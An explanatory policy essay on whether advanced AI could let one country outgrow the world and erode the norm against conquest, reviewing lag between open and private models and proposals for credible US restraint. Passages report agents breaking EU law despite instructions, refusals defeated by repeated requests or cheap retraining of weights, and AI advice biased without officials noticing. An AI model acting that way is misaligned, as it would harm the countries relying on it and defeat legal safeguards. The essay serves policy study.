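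Raw materials are harder to replace than factories. In the illustration, the leader's output grows 39-fold in 14 years. Even if the leader halved the material needed per unit of output every five years, it would still use between five and six times as much material as before. Much of that would probably have to come from abroad, and the countries that own the mines could tax exports or refuse to sell.

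### Whether rivals can copy the leader

Davidson is least certain about copying. A country behind the frontier can adopt technology that others have already paid to develop, which is how Japan and later China grew so quickly in the 20th century. AI companies also have strong reasons to sell abroad, because their systems are most useful when combined with workers, factories and materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, workers in Germany might use an American AI system to learn how to build advanced robots in an existing factory. The German government could then tax the robots, and German engineers could take them apart.

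The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson therefore thinks the United States could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. Such an effort might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy. It might also happen if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries together, as they have begun to do by restricting exports of AI chips.

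Members of such a bloc would have to trust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might prevent this. The dispute over Greenland is a reason to be less confident, because it arose between two allied democracies, Denmark and the United States.

Copying might also be too slow to matter. If AI made a country's research 100 times as fast, it would make 50 years of ordinary progress in six months. A foreign company that took a year to copy one of the country's robots would end up with an obsolete model. Secrets might also leak less often, since fewer people would know them. This argument is strongest if the rival has only human engineers. If the rival has AI that is a few months behind, it can use that AI to copy faster too. A supplier with a monopoly, such as the Dutch chip-equipment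 maker ASML, could also refuse the leader's terms and wait for the rival to catch up.

### How far ahead the United States is

The gap between American and Chinese models is currently a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models whose weights anyone can download with models whose weights companies keep private. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best models with private weights, which are American. The best downloadable American model was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only released models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

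This gap has changed little in a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten for most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the gap is now growing again.

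Rankings can mislead about who is catching up. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap in October at a record low of about 3 percent, though a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

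Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) argues that technology is spreading. It finds that downloadable models can do tasks of a given length about four months after private ones. The task length they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for private models. If both trends continued, downloadable models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open software, and the gap reopens whenever a leading company releases a better model.

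*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that private models will stay ahead of downloadable ones. It suggests that companies with many paying users can train on those users' feedback and spend the revenue on better models. Downloadable models keep improving, but the newsletter describes them as in "perpetual catch-up".

Chips may matter more than the quality of the best model. Two countries with the same model are very unequal if one can run ten times as many copies. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own chips, but it did not give China more chips.

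American restrictions are making this shortage worse. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that losing this access entirely could lengthen the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, has fallen behind schedule partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). So governments and companies can slow the spread of AI, although they have not stopped it.

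### Whether AI research is speeding up

A lead of 93 days matters more if the economy is growing quickly. If output doubled every two years, a country 93 days ahead would be about 9 percent larger than its rival. If output doubled every month, it would be about eight times as large. Davidson's argument therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research and production.

Some evidence suggests that research has accelerated. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, or seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks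 AI could help produce a burst of discoveries about training as early as 2027.

AI may not have caused the faster fall. The blogger gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to train larger models for two years and then applied two years of human research all at once, which would produce a sudden improvement that might not continue. Another blogger makes a similar point about OpenAI's rival Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, but OpenAI's had done the same in 2024, when AI was much less useful for research. Anthropic may have made the same advance a year later.

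Loss also does not capture improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss, but Lorica notes that their capability scores were 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss record in reply to OpenAI's proposal that companies agree not to pass certain limits until they can monitor their models well enough. If only American companies kept to such limits, a Chinese company three months behind could soon catch up.

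Technology now spreads fast enough to prevent one country from outgrowing the rest of the world. Nobody has yet seen research move so fast that a three-month lead would be decisive, but the events of 2026 make such speed easier to imagine than it was a year ago.

### What would be left of the norm

If one country did outgrow the others, it would have much less to gain economically from conquest. A country with 90 percent of world output could add only 11 percent to its economy by seizing everything else. If its economy were growing at 30 percent a year, it would gain as much in about five months without conquering anyone. The norm against conquest might then survive because the only country able to break it would have little reason to do so.

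That restraint would weaken once growth slowed. Davidson expects the leader eventually to reach the limits of technology, after which other countries could catch up. A government that foresaw this might want more land and minerals while it was still far ahead, and no other country would be strong enough to punish it for taking them.

The leader might also gain control of other countries without taking their territory. Egypt's ruler borrowed heavily in Europe, sold his shares in the Suez Canal to Britain in 1875 and stopped paying his debts the next year. British and French officials took over the country's finances several years before British troops occupied it in 1882. Newfoundland, then a dominion, gave up self-government in 1934 because of its debts, and a British-appointed commission ran it until it joined Canada in 1949.

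Buying up a country would become very cheap for the leader. If a poor country produces $20 billion a year and its buildings and equipment are worth four times that, those assets would cost a leader that produces $30 trillion a year about one day's output. After 14 years of growth at the rates in the illustration, they would cost less than an hour's output. But owners would raise their prices, and a government could refuse to let foreigners buy.

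Keeping legal title to its territory gives a weak state a way to take back control. In 2008 the South Korean company Daewoo Logistics negotiated a 99-year lease on 1.3 million hectares of Madagascar, reportedly about half the country's farmland. Public anger at the deal helped bring down the government, and the new president cancelled the lease. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956. Britain, France and Israel attacked, but Egypt kept the canal, largely because the United States put financial pressure on Britain to withdraw. A country that nationalised the leader's property would have no country stronger than the leader to help it.

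Dependence on foreign AI could be harder to escape than debt. If a country's hospitals, tax office and army all relied on the leading country's AI systems, the leading country could threaten to switch them off. It could also bias the advice the systems gave, and officials might never notice. The dependent country would keep its borders and its seat at the United Nations but lose much of its ability to make its own decisions. No state would have seized its territory by force, so the norm would not have been broken.

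A company, rather than a government, might gain this kind of control. Davidson imagines one that starts with $1 trillion of factories and robots and doubles them every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, since the company would first need a near-monopoly on advanced AI and its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

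### Territory that nobody owns

The norm protects land that already belongs to a state, so it does not cover outer space, the high seas or the unclaimed part of Antarctica. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson argues that a leading country could make a temporary advantage permanent by collecting much of the rest. A country with 90 percent of world output might take 90 percent of the solar system's resources. Other countries could later match its technology but would have few resources left to use it on. A country with 60 percent of world output might take far more than 60 percent of the resources if arriving first gave it a large advantage, though Davidson does not know whether it would.

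Several treaties limit such claims. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from appropriating any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use and occupation. It does not clearly forbid a company from keeping what it mines, and a 2015 American law lets US citizens own such material.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bars states from claiming sovereignty over the high seas or the deep seabed, and an international authority licenses mining there. The United States has never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 freezes seven countries' existing claims and forbids new ones while it is in force, and a later protocol bans mining.

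These rules mostly forbid ownership rather than use. A country could fill the best orbits with solar collectors without claiming them as territory, and this might affect latecomers in much the same way as a claim would.

### Whether rivals would fight first

Other governments might not wait to find out how a country with 90 percent of world output would treat them. The commitment problem would make it hard for them to trust the leader's promises. In the illustration, the others together produce more than the leader for about five years. If they wanted to stop the leader by force, they would have reason to act during those years.

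Countries facing a rising power have sometimes accommodated it and sometimes considered attacking it early. The United States overtook Britain economically in the late 19th century, and Britain gave way in several disputes and withdrew most of its forces from the Americas. In 1914, some German leaders favoured an early war because they expected Russia to be too strong by about 1917. Britain could trust American intentions more than Germany could trust Russia's, and the Atlantic separated Britain from the United States.

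A preventive war against the United States or China would also mean attacking a nuclear power, and the attackers would have to form a coalition of countries that were all getting richer by trading with their target. Rivals would be more likely to begin by withholding raw materials, stealing technology or sabotaging data centres. An embargo would hurt the leading country most in the early years, before it had found substitutes, but its rivals would also be least certain then that it was going to outgrow them.

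## A proposal to make restraint credible

Rivals would have less reason to attack a country that was about to overtake them if they believed it would leave them alone afterwards. Patell and Guest, who work at AI policy institutes, examine how the United States could persuade its rivals of this. They want to prevent "trampling", the use of a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under the policy of restraint they propose, the United States could still build very powerful AI.

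Three shorter pieces from early 2026 deal with related ideas. Lonergan and Jensen argued for restraint at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. At RAND, Mazarr wrote about stability on the way to superintelligence, and Frelinger and Mueller proposed a "rideout" strategy.

### Why a stronger state might break its promise

A promise of restraint has to hold even when breaking it is most tempting and least dangerous. A penalty of $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of the American economy today. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year for 14 years, the same penalty would be less than 0.01 percent of it. By then other countries might be too weak to punish a broken promise, and American voters might not want to punish one that made them richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

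They call the other obstacle the type shift problem. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election or change course once domination is within reach. Nobody in office has ever had so much power, so officials' past behaviour is a poor guide to how they would use it. The dispute over Greenland showed how quickly American aims can change.

### Which costs make a promise believable

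Governments can make their statements more believable by attaching a cost to them. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which has four kinds of cost:

- **Tying hands:** the government will pay later if it breaks its word. A president might publicly promise to respect rivals' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation.
- **Sunk costs:** the government pays at once and cannot get the money back, as when it mobilises troops.
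- **Installment costs:** the government will have to pay later whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad.
- **Reducible costs:** the government pays now but can recover some of the cost later. Bomb shelters, for example, repay part of their price if war comes. To show restraint, a government could hand over assets that it would get back only if it left its rivals alone.

Sunk and installment costs can show that a government is willing to fight, but they can't show restraint, because an aggressive government would gain even more from looking peaceful than a restrained one would.

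The paper's appendices prove this with a simple model. Suppose A is about to gain a decisive advantage, B will attack first unless A reassures it, and each side would lose 30 in a war. An aggressive A would gain 100 by dominating B, and a restrained A would gain nothing. If the signal requires A to sacrifice 20, both kinds of government will send it, because they would lose more in a war, so B learns nothing. Requiring a larger sacrifice, such as 50, makes matters worse, because only an aggressive government would then send the signal. A restrained government will sacrifice no more than 30, but an aggressive one will sacrifice up to 130, since it avoids a loss of 30 now and gains 100 later.

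A penalty that falls on A only if it dominates B works better. For the promise to hold, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from domination. If the gain is 100 and the penalty is 60, an aggressive A still comes out 40 ahead by breaking its word. With a penalty of at least 100, either kind of government would keep the promise, so it doesn't matter that B can't tell which kind it faces.

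Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be a large enough penalty without other measures. They think it would still have some effect, because a country that could outgrow its rivals might not want to become a tyrant instead.

The alternative is to remove the option of domination. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitments, which change a government's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove some of its choices, as when an army burns its boats. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make trampling very difficult or impossible, even for a government that wanted to.

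### How much reassurance a rival needs

Rivals do not have to be certain they are safe. Suppose B would lose 100 units if it were dominated and 20 in a war that was sure to prevent domination. B does better to wait if it thinks the chance of domination is below 20 percent.

Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage. If it can, they see a 60 percent chance that the United States will gain it first, and an 80 percent chance that it would then trample China. The overall risk of being trampled is 24 percent, which is high enough that they would attack. If American reassurance lowered the last figure from 80 to 60 percent, the overall risk would fall to 18 percent and they would wait. This is why Patell and Guest think that several weak measures together might be enough.

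Changes of leadership make reassurance harder. Suppose the United States is certain to gain the advantage, and a restrained American government has a 5 percent chance of turning aggressive each year. The chance that it has turned aggressive is about 19 percent after four years and 23 percent after five. A rival could accept the risk of waiting if it expected to catch up within four years, but not if it expected to take longer. A large enough penalty for breaking the promise would make changes of leadership matter much less, because even an aggressive successor would keep the promise unless it valued domination more than its predecessors had expected.

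### Writing sovereignty into AI systems

AI companies write documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their systems should behave, and train the systems to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule that the systems respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. A system trained to follow this rule would refuse if an officer asked it to plan an annexation.

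*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi 2025) similarly proposes AI agents that would obey their owners unless an instruction violated a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would spend some computing time working out whether the action was legal. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that two leading countries might want to agree now on how they will behave once they have much more capable AI, but that such an agreement is harder to believe if their AI agents would break the law for them.

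Current AI systems are not reliable enough for this. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes tests of whether AI agents doing realistic work would break European Union law. When the testers gave them the text of the law and examples of the exact breaches to avoid, average compliance rose only from 31 to 44 percent. The best model reached 70 percent.

Developers could probably do better by training a system specifically to obey one treaty. But a government bent on conquest could keep asking. If a system refused 70 percent of unlawful requests and each attempt was independent, the government would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. *Mind The Gap* (2026) also identifies a technical gap in Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal, which relies on an AI agent being able to reason through a legal question and then refuse.

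An AI system that won't help take another state's land needs a way to determine whose land it is. Russia claims Donbas, for example, and China claims Taiwan. A system whose geography came from Russian government maps could help annex Donetsk without detecting any breach of the UN Charter. The specification would therefore have to list the borders or name somebody to rule on them.

### Verification, reversal and succession

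Rivals would have to be sure that the AI systems they knew about would refuse to help overpower them, and that there were no secret ones. To check the known systems, they would need access to technology that the United States wants to keep secret. They would also have to keep checking, because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. To rule out secret systems, they might have to track most of the large computing facilities in the United States.

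Another approach is to keep dangerous abilities out of AI systems, perhaps with chips that enforce limits on what the systems can do. Patell and Guest note that such chips may take several years to develop. Even a system with no knowledge of weapons could still do general scientific research that the government could then use to build them.

AI systems also help to build their successors. To preserve the guarantee, each generation would have to refuse to work on any new system that lacked it. Nobody knows how to make a rule last through many generations of AI, and a method for doing so would be dangerous. People might be unable to correct a badly written rule, and a dictator could use the same method to make orders permanent.

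### Checks inside the government

A president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, but the next president could replace them. Laws are harder to reverse. Patell and Guest suggest public procedures for changing the specifications of government AI systems, and audits whenever somebody removes a safeguard.

Patell and Guest also propose changes to Special Access Programs, which cover the Pentagon's most secret projects and would probably include new AI weapons. The defence secretary can restrict information about some of these programmes to a few senior members of Congress and their staff. Their proposal would end this for AI weapons.

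Congress could demand a say before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Under present law, presidents who send forces into hostilities without authorisation must tell Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. But the Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities".

Any new law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill, which Congress never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. The American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 took only a few hours, and a first strike by AI weapons might involve no members of the armed forces. A president could also attack through a covert action, and in extraordinary circumstances would have to tell only eight congressional leaders.

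These reforms could backfire. If Congress suddenly passed strict rules for AI weapons, rivals might conclude that the United States was about to acquire such weapons.

### Collateral, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also discuss three stronger mechanisms, which they call speculative. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable as collateral. The United States could put a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and keep using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay there indefinitely, so the deterrent would have no end date. But the collateral would have to grow with the American economy for its loss to remain serious. The United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would then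 have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The host might also threaten to seize the chips in an unrelated dispute.

Active shields are weapons that cannot fire unless an enemy has attacked. Rivals would want to inspect these weapons, and would be reassured only if the shields made up a large part of the American arsenal. Both sides would also have reasons to fool the sensors that detect an attack, the United States to unlock its weapons and its rivals to keep them locked.

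A geographical limit would be simpler, because a missile would need only its location to shut itself down on entering a rival's airspace. Patell and Guest give the example of an American Minuteman III nuclear missile. But a Minuteman with this limit could not retaliate against that rival either, so the United States would give up part of its nuclear deterrent. Even purely defensive weapons can help an aggressor, since a missile defence might stop retaliation.

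Automatic degradation would disable something valuable if sensors detected an American first strike. For example, a switch might cut power to military data centres. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force.

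A machine could impose the penalty without anyone's agreement, but an enemy might fake evidence of a first strike so that the machine shuts down American data centres before the enemy attacks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly warns that commitments made through AI systems can leave people with no way out of a crisis and make extortion easier.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

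Diplomacy is the least demanding measure on the list. Patell and Guest regard private assurances as "cheap talk" because giving them requires no sacrifice. But regular meetings can show whether a government's aims are changing, and they let the United States find out before it is too late whether rivals believe its promises.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

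In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

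The next day Bessent announced the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Human control helps prevent accidents but does little to prevent conquest, since people ordered the invasions of Kuwait and Ukraine. Nothing reported from these talks limits what either country could do to the other if it gained a large lead in AI. When Bessent announced the agreement in an interview, he also argued that American companies had to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week.

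Rivals may also misread an attempt to reassure them. Asia Times (2026) describes how Chinese state media and commentators took the American request for AI talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race. If they saw a promise of restraint the same way, the promise might encourage China to demand more.

### Whether restraint concedes too much

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would mainly benefit the United States itself, because a war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging even for the winner. They are responding to the objection that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. Restraint is worthwhile as long as the risk of such a war outweighs the benefit of being able to overpower rivals. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win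 a nuclear war.

This is a good answer where restraint means giving up only the power to destroy another state. It is weaker where the same measure would make it harder for the United States to defend its partners. If American missiles could not enter Chinese airspace, Beijing would feel safer but would also know that the missiles could not hit its ports during an invasion of Taiwan. Patell and Guest also recognise that adversaries might use these mechanisms to press for commitments that go well beyond respect for sovereignty. They leave open how to prevent this, and how China or other countries could make similar promises.

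### Whether restraint could replace the norm's older supports

Restraint would protect far fewer countries than the norm against conquest does. It is meant to stop rivals from starting a preventive war, so the United States would have little reason to reassure countries too weak to start one. It also covers only threats to a state's survival, and a state can survive losing a province or an island, as Denmark would have survived losing Greenland.

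Most of the measures also depend on the same things that support the norm now. A government suffers for breaking a promise only if its voters object or other countries can still withhold something valuable, and an escrow works only if its host can keep hold of the collateral. AI could weaken all three conditions. The measures should therefore work best while the leading country still needs others, which is also when its rivals have the strongest reason to attack. They might prevent a war during that period, but they would do much less to protect other countries' territory afterwards.

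Rules built into AI systems are the main exception, because they could partly restore the restraint lost when robots replace soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. The rules would work only if the government had not undone the robots' training. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* make a similar case for building rules into AI agents that work for governments, since these agents could stop an unlawful act before it happened.

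A rule against conquest could protect Denmark as well as China, but how well it worked would depend on who could change it. If the president could remove it in secret, it would be no more reliable than the president's own promise. Requiring a public vote in Congress to remove it would force a president planning a conquest to warn the target country first.
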